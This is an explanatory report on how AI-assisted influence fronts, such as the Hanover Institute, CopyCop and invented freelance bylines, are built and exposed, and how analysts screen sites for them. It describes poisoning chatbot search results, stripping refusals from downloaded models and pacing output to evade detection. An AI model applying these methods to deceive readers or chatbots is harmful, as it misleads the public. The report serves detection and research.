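Of the four checks, only the one on money gives a clear answer. Piro Inc, an American media production company, created the site for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency. The site discloses this, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, and The Guardian found a foreign-agent notice at the foot of every page. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* credits Politico with spotting the site first. The earliest reports appeared on 14 August.

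### Foreign-agent filings as evidence

The notice is there because of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a US law of 1938. People who do publicity or political work in the United States for a foreign government generally have to register with the Justice Department, report their contracts and payments, label what they publish and hand in copies within 48 hours. Piro handed in copies quickly. Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Did Israel Expel Palestinians From Their Land?* (2026) is dated 10 August, and a stamp shows that the department received it the next afternoon. The department had received other Hanover material by 7 August, a week before the first news reports, so anyone who read the new filings might have found the institute before then.

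Some of the names missing from the website also appear in the filings. Hai Tran registered on 22 July as a subcontractor to Piro on the Israeli account and gave his position as "digital strategist". Tran founded Res, a company that helps businesses get chatbots to cite them. A file on Hanover's site, meant to tell AI systems what the site contained, at first described Res instead of the institute. The Guardian saved a copy on 13 August, and the operators have since replaced the file. Piro also named two Israeli officials it deals with, one of them an adviser to the foreign minister. In the filing, quoted by Gizmodo, Piro said its goal was to "educate the U.S. public regarding Israel and related issues".

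Piro's contract is worth $1 million over two work orders, according to The Guardian, and Responsible Statecraft reported that Piro had received $900,000. The money comes through Havas Media Germany, part of the European advertising group Havas. Havas's American subsidiary used to be a registered agent for Israel and had to itemise what it received. It ended that registration on 31 October 2025, a week after the German company began paying an American contractor directly. Foreign clients don't have to file, so Havas no longer discloses anything.

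The Guardian had to combine the filings of separate American firms to see the size of the campaign. Two of the firms, Clock Tower X and Targeted Communications Global, had received a total of about $24.9 million from Havas. The reporters also searched Israeli procurement records and found no contract with Havas that covered those payments. The most recent Havas contract they found had expired in March 2024.

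A filing like Piro's is strong evidence, because a company has little reason to invent a foreign client and can face prosecution for lying to the department. A missing filing means almost nothing. The law covers people who act for foreign governments inside the United States, so ChatGPT users in Russia would not have had to register.

### Does disclosure stop it being a front?

Hanover presents itself as independent, but a front also has to conceal its sponsor. It is less clear that Hanover does this, because anyone who scrolls to the bottom of a page can find the notice. Daniel Rosenberg, a co-founder of Piro, has said that Israel hired the firm "to put accurate, sourced facts into the public record". Israel's foreign ministry has said that the state does not conduct influence operations in the United States and takes care to follow American law.

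The funding page is harder to defend. A sentence added after the first news reports reads, "An earlier version of this page said the Institute operated without external funding". The page claims that this was true at the time, which is hard to believe. Piro created the institute, Tran had registered to work on the Israeli account by 22 July, and the run of reports that The Guardian counted began on 6 August. One report has an original date of 26 June, so someone may have written the funding page before the Israeli contract began. But nothing on the site suggests that the institute ever operated independently of Piro.

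Hanover was therefore a front for as long as it denied outside funding while Israel was paying for it. If the notice was already at the foot of the page during that time, it contradicted the denial. The notice and the funding page now agree, so Hanover no longer hides its sponsor and, on a strict reading of the definition, isn't a front. It is still misleading, because it attributes the reports to an institute that doesn't exist. A hurried reader may also miss the notice, which is only at the bottom of the page, and a chatbot may leave it out.

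### NGOs with real papers

A genuine registration can belong to an organisation that stopped operating years ago. *Indian Chronicles* (2020), by the Brussels group EU DisinfoLab, describes an operation that revived the names of defunct NGOs, some of them accredited to the United Nations, and used them to campaign against Pakistan, including at the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva. EU DisinfoLab traced the operation to an Indian business called the Srivastava Group. One of the revived NGOs was the Commission to Study the Organization of Peace, which had stopped work in the 1970s. Its former chairman, the international lawyer Louis Sohn, died in 2006 but supposedly attended a session of the council in 2007 and an event in Washington in 2011.

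The accreditations were real, so these NGOs would have passed a check of the legal body, but checking the people involved showed they were fake. When a body claims a long history, an investigator therefore needs to ask whether anyone from the original organisation is still involved, or at least remembers handing it over. EU DisinfoLab did not name the Indian government as the sponsor.

The Foundation to Battle Injustice would pass even more of the checks. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late Russian businessman behind the Wagner mercenary group and the Internet Research Agency, set it up in 2021 as a human rights organisation. It is openly Russian, and its head, Mira Terada, is a real person who uses her own name. But it accuses Ukraine and Western governments of terrible crimes, often on the word of anonymous witnesses, and Storm-1516 has spread some of its stories. The accusations are original,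 so a search for copied text would find nothing wrong. An investigator has to check the facts, which takes much longer. Prigozhin's role was no secret, so the foundation, like Hanover now, is a doubtful example of a front.

The Beltway Grid Policy Centre, another supposed think tank, failed the check on its people because nobody could trace its staff. This is weaker evidence than the Burke Institute's list. A professor's statement that she never agreed to be listed is conclusive, but someone who can't be found may be either invented or a junior researcher with a common name and no social media accounts. Untraceable staff are a good reason to go on to the other three checks, but they aren't enough to show that an organisation is fake.

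### The Social Research Center

The Social Research Center would have passed most of these checks. It presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. In October 2026, OpenAI exposed it in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* as part of a Russian operation that the company calls "Dark Clark". The operators appear to have controlled the center through an invented woman named Mia Clark. They recruited people in Latin America to do the research, and OpenAI believes these people did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the center published appeared to be the recruits' original research and not AI text.

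An investigator who wrote to the researchers would have reached real people who could truthfully confirm that they worked there. A search for sentences from their original articles would have turned up no earlier version, and an AI detector would have found little. With local staff, the center could easily have had a local address and registration too. The subject probably also helped, since few people look for Russian propaganda in articles about Indian migrants in Latin America.

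The remaining things to check are Mia Clark and the centre's funding. The staff can't vouch for the centre, but they can say who hired them, whether they have ever met Clark, and which company in which country pays their wages. Peace Data's freelancers were in the same position in 2020 with "Alice Schultz". Even bad answers would only be grounds for suspicion, because plenty of honest organisations hire people they have never met, and some pay them through another company.

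The operators exposed the center through their own reports. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, some of which described the center, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models for campaign material. If they had written the reports without ChatGPT, the center might still be running unnoticed.

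The same operation also used much cruder deceptions, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Peru from an address that posed as Lima's regional education directorate, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament, but warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. A head teacher could have found out that the email was fake by ringing the directorate. The Social Research Center was harder to check because its only contact was Mia Clark.

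OpenAI did not name a sponsor, though it found signs of a link to an organisation that reportedly took over from Prigozhin's influence operations.

### Invented journalists in real outlets

Operators don't need their own institute if existing publications will print their work. An Iranian operation that OpenAI calls "Bogus Bylines" invented seven freelance writers, most of them supposedly American, and pitched articles under their names about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles, counting reprints, in about a dozen outlets. One by "Ervin B. Hoskins" in a small Florida newspaper warned about the consequences of the war (Mina, *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, 2026). Others under his name appeared on the British site Middle East Monitor and the American site Daily Kos. Daily Kos told NPR that one of the writers had posted in its community section, which its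 staff do not review before publication.

Checking the outlets' legal body or funding would not have helped here, because the outlets are real and had no known connection to the operators. The articles would probably have passed a check too. The operators used ChatGPT to polish long English drafts and to write the emails to editors. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that this made the language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

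The articles OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026 and average about one a month under each name, which is not a suspicious amount. Hanover, by contrast, published 73 reports in two days.

A quick search for the writers would have reassured an editor, because the operators had given them biographies and accounts on Facebook, Instagram and X, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). To confirm that a writer was real, the editor would have needed to ask someone outside the operation who knew them, such as a former employer or another editor who had met them. Small outlets seldom have time for this. Paying contributors helps a little, because the outlet then needs their bank details and often their tax details, but an outlet that accepts free opinion pieces may never ask for either.

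Iran Journal reports that one of the seven names, "Michael Harrison", had already drawn attention in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. Articles from the group were still appearing in October.

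## What language models change in cost and in traces

A fake newspaper needs dozens of ordinary articles a day, and its operators usually take them from real news sites. Before language models, they had to copy the articles word for word or pay someone to rewrite them. DC Weekly, an early CopyCop site, is the best-documented case of a switch from copying to machine rewriting, because researchers saved nearly every post before anyone publicly exposed the site.

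### The production line

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, used those posts to work out how the site operated. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles from a few partisan outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit in the United States and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the outlet's name with their own. On 20 September they began using a language model to score articles for importance, and took most of the articles from Fox News and Russian state media. A Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax agency scored 75, partly because it might affect trust in government. The operators presumably picked the articles with high scores. The model then rewrote them to fit a political brief, translating where necessary, and the new versions appeared the same day with the original pictures.

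The operators' instructions to the model are public because prompts leaked into the articles. One article still contained a note that the text "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". Anyone who read the articles before publication would have deleted such notes, so the operators probably published at least some articles automatically.

Wack and colleagues think most of these articles served as a backdrop for more than a dozen invented stories, mainly about Ukrainian corruption. One, about yachts that President Zelensky had supposedly bought, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress.

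### CopyCop's own models

One of DC Weekly's first rewritten articles ended with a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. By early 2025 CopyCop's operators were very likely running models on their own servers instead. Recorded Future thinks they used uncensored versions of Llama 3, which Meta lets anyone download. Uncensored versions have been altered so that they rarely refuse a request.

The evidence comes partly from John Mark Dougan, who very likely runs the sites. He has spoken publicly about using an uncensored Llama model, and during a French television interview, his screen showed a script that called a program for running models locally. The exact version is more of a guess, because Recorded Future relied on a leaked reply that gave January 2023 as the end of the model's training data, then chose the two most popular uncensored versions that roughly fitted that date. The firm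 acknowledges that models are often wrong about their own training dates.

At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased and that none was very good for amplifying Russian news. He had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train a model on. He probably also avoided commercial services for practical reasons, since OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, and a commercial provider can read a customer's requests and close the account. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, reportedly helped pay for the servers.

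This independence lowered the quality of the output. The two likely models are small, and removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. The operators wanted the model to return each article as JSON, a format that lets a program place the headline and body on a page. Sometimes the model instead returned a message saying that the text was unclear and requesting more context, and the site published it. In February 2025 one of the American sites published a message saying that the model couldn't visit external websites.

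An operator who uses a commercial model risks exposure by its provider, while CopyCop's operators exposed themselves to anyone who read their sites. This trade-off has probably eased since 2025, because an operator starting now could download a much better model.

### What 560,000 words cost

The Hanover Institute, a site the American company Piro built for Israel, is a good test of how language models change costs. Its 124 reports averaged about 4,500 words (Wullman, *124 reports in nine days*, 2026). The company has not said how it wrote them, but Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) describes running twelve of them through the AI detector GPTZero, which flagged eleven as machine-written with high confidence and the other with moderate confidence.

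AI companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. English text has about four tokens for every three words, so Hanover's 560,000 words come to about 750,000 tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, costs $40 per million output tokens and GPT-6.2 Sol costs $10, according to *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026). The smaller GPT-6 Luna costs 50 cents per million, according to OpenAI's price list.

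For human writers, the table uses the $100 to $250 per article that Peace Data, a Russian front in 2020, paid its freelancers. At an assumed 1,000 words per article, Hanover's output would equal 560 articles.

| Writer | Rate | Cost of 560,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 per million tokens | $0.38 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 per million tokens | $7.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 per million tokens | $30 |
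| Freelancers | $100 to $250 per 1,000 words | $56,000 to $140,000 |

The model prices understate the cost of a real project because they cover only the finished text. Suppose Astra read 100,000 tokens of source material for each report, at $8 per million, and wrote ten tokens of reasoning and discarded drafts for every token Hanover published. The bill would be about $400, still less than 1% of what the freelancers would have cost.

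The time saved may matter more. Hanover published almost 354,000 words on 12 and 13 August. Writing that much in two days would take 177 people, each finishing 1,000 words a day, although the company may have prepared some of the reports earlier. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm, had 400 people producing almost 1,000 pieces of content a week in 2016, many of them just memes and comments.

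The savings are modest for a sponsor like Israel. The company behind Hanover has received $900,000, and even the most expensive freelancers would have cost less than a sixth of that. A small advertising business that couldn't have paid $56,000 gains much more.

Prices are also falling quickly. OpenAI cut the output price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $6 to $1.20 per million tokens in July 2026, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, costs less than half of that. At GPT-6 Luna's price, Hanover's bill for finished text would have fallen from $4.50 to 38 cents, a saving that hardly matters. But low prices make it affordable to have a model check every article before publication, which could catch most prompt leaks.

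### What a model can't supply

Domains and hosting now cost more than the text. A common domain costs roughly $10 to $15 a year, so 300 would cost $3,000 to $4,500 a year. That is still little money, but somebody has to register each domain, and Recorded Future found at least 43 throwaway email addresses behind CopyCop's French sites alone. Operators can save on hosting by putting many sites on one server, but this makes the sites easier to link to one another.

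Credible people are much harder to get than text. The operators of the International Burke Institute could fill its site for free, but they had to borrow the names of real people to serve as its experts.

In April 2026 Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* described an attempt to automate this part of the work too. The site, The Wire by Acutus, had published 94 articles since late December. Software drafted and reviewed them, and bots with fake bylines emailed real people for quotes, according to Tom's Hardware. One of the bots, "Michael Chen", wrote to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode about an AI bill in Tennessee. Calvin found the email odd and forwarded it to Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI safety non-profit. Johnston could find no such reporter and began investigating. He concluded that a political group linked to OpenAI appeared to be funding the site,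 though he is a critic of the AI industry. The bots saved the operators from hiring reporters, but their emails also gave evidence to people likely to investigate the site.

Producing text cheaply also does not guarantee readers. CyberScoop reported that posts sharing articles from Doppelganger, the Russian operation that cloned newspapers, got at most a handful of views each. The Burke Institute's social media posts did little better, although some Telegram channels connected with its operators had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

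### Before and after at DC Weekly

Wack and colleagues also used DC Weekly to measure the effects of using a language model in practice. They compared the site before and after 20 September 2023, using 22,889 articles from April to November. This is better evidence than a laboratory experiment in one respect, because the propagandists themselves chose the model, wrote the prompts and picked the articles.

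Output per day rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. It had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before the drop as their baseline, which makes the estimate more conservative. The model may not explain the whole increase. A program can copy an article at least as fast as a model can rewrite it, so the operators could have published more copies at any time. They may also have changed their software or staff when they made the switch, as Wack and colleagues acknowledge.

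The researchers measured the range of topics with entropy. They used a statistical model with 28 topics to estimate the share, *p*, of each article that belonged to each topic. An article's entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero if the article is about a single topic and highest if it covers all 28 equally. The average rose by about 55%, from 0.29 to 0.45.

This shows that individual articles mixed more topics, which doesn't necessarily mean that the site covered more subjects. A newspaper with 28 specialist reporters, each writing about one subject, would score zero. The change in sources is clearer evidence of a wider range. Before the switch, the operators depended on outlets that already had the slant they wanted. Afterwards, they could take a mainstream or Russian-language article and have the model add the slant.

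Between June and October, articles also mentioned guns and crime much more often, and coverage shifted from domestic towards foreign news. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October explains some of this, but the rise in mentions of guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The switch to Fox News as a source might explain that rise.

Wack and colleagues tested persuasion in a survey experiment with 880 American adults, using ten DC Weekly articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the author's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. With only ten articles from each period, the experiment could have missed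 a small loss of persuasiveness, but a large one is unlikely, even though professional partisan writers wrote the older articles.

### How common machine-written news has become

Hanley and Durumeric were among the first to measure machine-written news on a large scale. For *Machine-Made Media* (2023), they trained a detector and ran it on 15.46 million articles that 3,074 news sites published between January 2022 and May 2023. On sites that other researchers had labelled unreliable, the share of machine-written articles rose from 0.39% to 2.22%. On mainstream sites, it rose from 0.88% to 1.39%. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the share jumped on unreliable sites and small mainstream ones, but not on large mainstream ones.

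The starting figures are unreliable. At the setting tested, the detector wrongly flags 1% of human articles, so shares below 1% could consist entirely of mistakes. Some of the early flagged articles were probably machine-generated, though, since Bloomberg and the Associated Press were automating routine stories years before ChatGPT. The increase is more reliable, because the rate of mistakes should have stayed roughly the same.

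By the summer of 2025, about 9% of new articles in American newspapers were partly or wholly machine-written, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), which covers 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers. The share was higher in small local outlets. Of 200 flagged articles that the researchers checked by hand, 94% came from publishers that had not disclosed any use of AI. The 9% figure is not directly comparable with the 2023 figures, because it comes from a different detector and includes partly machine-written articles.

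In the newest web-wide measurements, *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found that sites with mostly machine-written text rose from 2.0% of its sample in late 2022 to 20.9% in 2026. The true share is probably higher, because the method wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human-written sites in tests and its detector misses text from the newest models. But the method could judge only sites with at least 15 substantial pages of English prose, about 9% of those the study started with.

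In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) counted pages in all languages instead of sites. They estimate that 24% of pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for the detectors' errors. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. They also mention a study by the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the share among newly published English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. The two results are hard to reconcile unless people are publishing faster or the studies cover different parts of the web.

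Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by how many links they receive from other well-linked sites, and found machine-written text on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected group and 27.5% in the least connected. Fake local newspapers would normally fall near the bottom of this ranking, but so do genuine small businesses, clubs and personal sites. A machine-written article on an obscure news site, which was unusual enough in 2022 to justify a closer look, is now only weak evidence that anything is wrong.

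### Old clues and new ones

Broken language used to be one of the easiest ways to spot a foreign operator. Peace Data hired freelancers partly to avoid it, and the Russians who promoted the Burke Institute told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. Language mistakes still appear where operators don't use a good model. One article on the institute's own site refers to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light instead of the English "traffic-light coalition". The Telegram channel American Observer, for which one of the operators made a profile picture, promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

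Word-for-word copying is also becoming rarer. Before September 2023, an investigator could find the source of any DC Weekly article with a text search. After that, text searches found nothing, though researchers could still match many articles to their originals by their shared facts, quotations and pictures. Similarly, a social media operator who once had hundreds of accounts post an identical message, which is easy to spot, can now give each account its own wording.

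Language models also leave new clues. Prompt leaks are the most useful because they can reveal the operator's political aims as well as the use of a model, but they appear in only a few articles, and only when nobody reads the text before publication.

A sudden burst of publishing, like Hanover's, is easier to look for. But a genuine organisation might publish as much when it moves its archive to a new website, and patient operators, such as the Iranians who invented seven freelance writers, can avoid a burst.

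A uniform style is visible only across many articles. Nearly all of Hanover's headlines are questions that someone might type into a chatbot, and 20 of its reports say in similar words that no court has reached a final verdict on accusations such as genocide or apartheid. A strict human editor could produce the same uniformity, so it is most useful alongside other evidence.

Using a commercial model also leaves records with its provider, as the Burke Institute's promoters found out. CopyCop's operators avoided this once they ran models on their own servers.

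### How much have models really changed?

Sceptics can cite Recorded Future's 2025 report on CopyCop, which described 200 new sites but found "only marginal improvements" in the network's methods. Its operators were still planting and spreading stories much as before. *Inside the CopyCop Playbook*, the firm's shorter summary for general readers, calls AI "the new engine of manipulation" and describes thousands of fake stories a day. The full report, which describes the models as mainly producing filler, is more convincing.

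The Burke Institute case also supports the sceptics. According to OpenAI, the institute's operators used ChatGPT mainly for posts promoting it. They also used it to write replies to Substack users, design logos and summarise Telegram channels in Russian. None of the articles on the institute's site came from OpenAI's models. The operators may have used a competitor's model, whose output OpenAI can't see. But a good model would probably have named the German coalition correctly, which suggests that they used ordinary translation software.

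Language models have clearly helped operators do more of what they already did. CopyCop's expansion into Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili would have been expensive with human translators, and Recorded Future cites it as an example of the models' value to such a network. But much of the extra output was of little use, since most of the new American sites were still idle in September 2025.

The sceptical account fits Hanover less well, because its reports were the purpose of the operation rather than filler. Hardly anyone would read all 124, but a chatbot that searches the web can pick out the one that matches a user's question. Responsible Statecraft cites an investigation by the news site Drop Site that found chatbots were already drawing on other websites a contractor had built for Israel.

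## Screening large numbers of sites

At the end of September 2026 there were 411.6 million registered domain names, according to CircleID's *DNIB Reports 411.6 Million Domain Name Registrations in Q3 2026*. More than 35.1 million new ones had appeared since the start of July, or about 380,000 a day, according to CircleID's *Global Domain Activity Trends Seen in Q3 2026*. That is too many sites for people to read, and an automated test that wrongly flagged only 1% of innocent sites would raise about 3,800 false alarms a day. Checking each one for ten minutes would take about 80 people working full time, so analysts have to narrow down the list of sites before they test any.

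### Where the candidates come from

The companies that run generic domain endings such as .com and .shop share a daily list of the names under each one, called a zone file. An analyst can find new names by comparing today's list with yesterday's. In *DarkDNS*, Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues (2024) counted 16.3 million new domains this way between November 2023 and January 2024. Most country endings, such as .de, don't take part, so these lists are a poor way to look for fake newspapers under them.

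The public logs of security certificates fill some of the gap and are often faster. Sommese and colleagues found 42% of new domains in the logs before the daily lists included them, half of these within 45 minutes of registration. The other 58% had no certificate yet. Certificates can also reveal subdomains that zone files leave out, such as the language editions of CopyCop's Truefact. About 1% of the new domains in the logs never reached a daily list because they were deleted within a day. Such short-lived domains matter a lot for detecting fraud but little here, because a fake newspaper has to stay online to be useful.

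These feeds supply names and dates but no articles, so the first filter is usually the name. One research team used 163 words that suggest news, including "herald" and "gazette" but also broad ones like "box" and "free". An analyst looking for French or Armenian fronts would need a different list. Registration dates help too, since CopyCop's operators registered 35 American domains on a single day. But *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026), which covers 1.52 million domains used mostly for other kinds of abuse, describes single-day registrations of thousands of domains at one registrar as widespread. A batch of 35 is therefore unremarkable for its size, but it is worth checking if all the names sound like American newspapers.

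A new domain may also stay empty for months, as the International Burke Institute's apparently did, so the analyst has to come back later or use a scanning service, which visits large numbers of sites and stores their text and code for searching. An analyst can search these scans for a phrase from an earlier prompt leak, or for a formatting mark that a chatbot leaves behind. He and Govindan found such a mark at the top of every car-maintenance guide that one site had published since ChatGPT came out. Scans can miss text, however. Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, captures little text from pages that a browser has to assemble.

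Readers and journalists send far fewer leads, but a much larger share of them are good. The Wire by Acutus came to light because one man thought an interview request was odd and forwarded it. People also report outlets just because they dislike them. One defence is to count a report only when several users make the same one, as the *FNDaaS* detection system does (Papadopoulos and Markatos, 2022), though this would not stop an organised campaign against an outlet.

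Analysts can also start from known sites and look for others connected to them, for instance through shared servers. *Navigating the Web of Misinformation* (2023) does this with browsing data. About 30,000 sites were one step away from known misinformation sites in the traffic, and the classifier flagged about 900 of them. Going a second step out raised the number of candidates fortyfold, to 1.2 million, but only roughly doubled the number flagged, to about 2,000.

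### Judging a site without reading it

Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, tested whether a computer could recognise disinformation sites from how they were set up. This could make detection faster, because an operator has to register a domain before publishing anything on it.

The team began with 758 sites that fact-checkers, journalists and researchers had listed. Of these, 575 were offline, but the team rebuilt the records of 368 from archives, which left 551 usable sites. They added 553 genuine news sites and 555 sites unrelated to news. They defined disinformation sites as those that look like news outlets but depart seriously from journalistic standards, including satire that readers could mistake for news. The definition doesn't require a site to hide who runs it, so a hoax site with a named owner would count.

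For each site they recorded 33 features, of which 18 described the domain, nine the certificate and six the hosting. The most useful feature was whether the domain name contained a news-related word, followed by the number of domains on the certificate. Disinformation sites more often used cheap registrars and mass-market hosting companies, while genuine newspapers tended to have old registrations with distant expiry dates. The server's location was little help, because most sites in all three groups were hosted in the United States.

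A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, then sorted the sites into the three groups. Its AUC for disinformation was 0.95, meaning it would give a randomly chosen disinformation site a higher disinformation score than a randomly chosen site from the other groups 95% of the time. Its AUC for each of the other two groups was 0.98.

Hounsel and colleagues then ran the model for five days on live feeds of new registrations, new certificates and links from Twitter and Reddit. It classified 1,326,151 sites. They checked 100 of the sites it had labelled as disinformation, all of which had appeared on Twitter, and the label was right for only 5%. With a sample that small, the true figure could be from about 2% to 11%. They found two sites that nobody had publicly reported.

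The sharp drop has several likely causes. Disinformation made up a third of the training set but a tiny part of the live feeds. The training examples were also old. Only about a third of the disinformation sites were still online, while all the news sites were, so the model may have learned to detect dead sites rather than fake ones. Two of its twelve strongest features were whether a site had a certificate and whether the certificate had expired, which could separate dead sites from live ones as easily as fake from real.

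The team considered 5% good enough for practical use because they could discard the false alarms quickly. *No Calm in The Storm* (2021) treats the same figure as a sign that the features were too weak. Either view can be reasonable, depending on the number of sites. Reading 100 sites to find five takes a day or two, but reading 100,000 to find 5,000 is impractical.

### Later systems

Papadopoulos and Markatos built the closest successor. They also ignored what the articles said and used technical features of 637 fake and 1,183 real news sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that reviews news sources. The AUC was 0.967. On 100 newly rated sites, their model flagged 19 as fake and was right about 14, or 74%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 5%, because a reviewer had already chosen to rate all 100 sites, so the model never had to pick out fake newspapers from among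 shops and hobby pages.

One of their findings also looks doubtful. The median age of the fake sites' domains was zero days, against 6,197 for the real ones. A site that a reviewer has rated is very unlikely to be zero days old, so many of the zeros probably stand for missing records, and the model may partly be detecting those gaps.

Researchers still use registration data. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) scores 2,672 domains partly on their age, popularity, appearances in fact-checks and security warnings. All of them come from existing lists of doubtful sites, so the dataset can't show how an honest new site would score. Such lists also go out of date. *Elevating Cyber Threat Intelligence against Disinformation Campaigns with LLM-based Concept Extraction* (Cotroneo, Natella and Orbinato, 2025) points out that operators can easily replace a domain, and *Detection and Discovery of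 Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs* (2024) notes that many addresses on older blocklists are now for sale.

Fraud researchers use similar clues. *ScamFerret* (2025) describes a language-model agent that looks up registration and certificate records to spot scam sites, and *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) reports about 93% accuracy in detecting suspicious domains behind adverts on news sites. Scam sites are probably easier to define and label than fake newspapers because their purpose is obvious.

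In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) instead judged sites only by their articles. A language model checked each article against search results and looked for bias, propaganda and misleading headlines, without being told which site had published the article. The data covered 300 sites and 25,141 articles. An article from a site's most recent year counted in full, one from the year before counted half, one from two years before a third, and so on. This weighting raised the accuracy of the factuality ratings from 90% to 95%.

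The method suits new sites, which have no reputation to look up. CopyCop's sites would be a hard test for it, because most of them publish little except rewritten real news, and a checker could read hundreds of articles on one without finding anything false.

Adding data on which sites people share together can help, although accuracy remains modest. Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) used such data in *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* to sort sites into three levels of reliability. Their accuracy was 63% with the articles' text and 53% without it.

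None of these newer projects repeats the five-day live test, so the 5% from 2020 is still the most realistic figure for this kind of screening.

### Why most flags are wrong

The base rate is the share of examined sites that are the kind the analyst is looking for. Suppose 300 of 100,000 candidate sites belong to one network, a base rate of 0.3%. A test that catches 95% of network sites and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 285 network sites and 997 others. About 22% of the 1,282 flagged sites would belong to the network.

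The test is very accurate, and most of its flags are wrong only because innocent sites are so common. If the list had contained 3,000 network sites, 75% of the flags would have been right, but only 3% would have been right if it had contained 30. Narrowing the candidates first can therefore matter more than improving the test.

A second test can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of network sites, also has a 1% false alarm rate, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. If the analyst runs it only on the 1,282 flagged sites, about 256 of the 285 network sites and about 10 of the 997 innocent ones stay flagged, so about 96% of the remaining flags are right. Together, the two tests miss about 44 of the 300 network sites. One person could review the 266 remaining sites in under seven weeks at an hour each.

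The false alarm rate depends on what the analyst is looking for. Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would be a poor detector of network sites, because so many other people use language models. If 20.9% of the 100,000 candidates were machine-written, as in He and Govindan's latest web sample, the detector would flag about 20,900 sites. Even if these included all 300 network sites, fewer than 2% of the flagged sites would belong to the network.

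### When two tests are really one

The second test did so well because it was independent of the first, which is hard to achieve in practice. For example, the first test might look for news-like domains registered in the past year, and the second for cheap shared hosting and a stock template. Both would often flag a genuine local newspaper that opened last spring, because it is new and has little money.

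The table shows the effect. In each row the second test still keeps 256 of the 285 network sites.

| Chance that an innocent site flagged by the first test also fails the second | Innocent sites left | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10 | 96% |
| 10% | 100 | 72% |
| 30% | 299 | 46% |
| 50% | 499 | 34% |

The second test might wrongly flag 1% of all innocent sites but 30% of the innocent sites that the first test flagged. An analyst who multiplied the two tests' overall false-positive rates would then expect both tests to flag 10 innocent sites, when they would flag 299.

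Registration clues are especially likely to overlap. One customer's bulk order or a registrar's one-day sale would give two sites both the same registrar and the same registration date, so the two matches may not be independent evidence. The analyst can measure the overlap by taking a random sample of the sites that failed the first test, checking by hand which are innocent, and counting how many of those also fail the second. It also helps to choose a second test whose errors have a different cause. For example, the analyst can follow a hosting test with a check on whether the site's reporters exist, because a new newspaper's low budget affects its hosting but not the existence of its reporters.

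### Who gets flagged by mistake

A reporter who loses her job when the town's newspaper closes might start a replacement. She might register a name with "courier" in it at the cheapest registrar, use its privacy service to hide her home address, rent shared hosting and install a free WordPress theme. Her site would then have most of the features that Hounsel and colleagues associated with disinformation. Papadopoulos and Markatos acknowledge that how their system would treat newer or less stable outlets is a valid question, but leave it to a wider debate about who should label news sites.

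Diaspora and exile media can also look much like foreign fronts from outside. An outlet run by journalists who fled a dictatorship may publish in one country's language from servers in another, and keep its staff's names off the site to protect relatives at home. A new charity can look suspicious because it hasn't yet had to file its first accounts.

People who use language models openly or harmlessly are probably the largest group. The mostly machine-written sites that He and Govindan found included those of plumbers and health clinics, as well as hobby blogs about bird care, gemstones and board games with no visible source of income. When they tested their method on 328 sites whose human-written text they had polished with a model, it wrongly flagged at most three in each trial. Its mistakes on purely human sites included one that hosts the Bible, which detectors can mistake for machine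 text because models have seen it so often in training.

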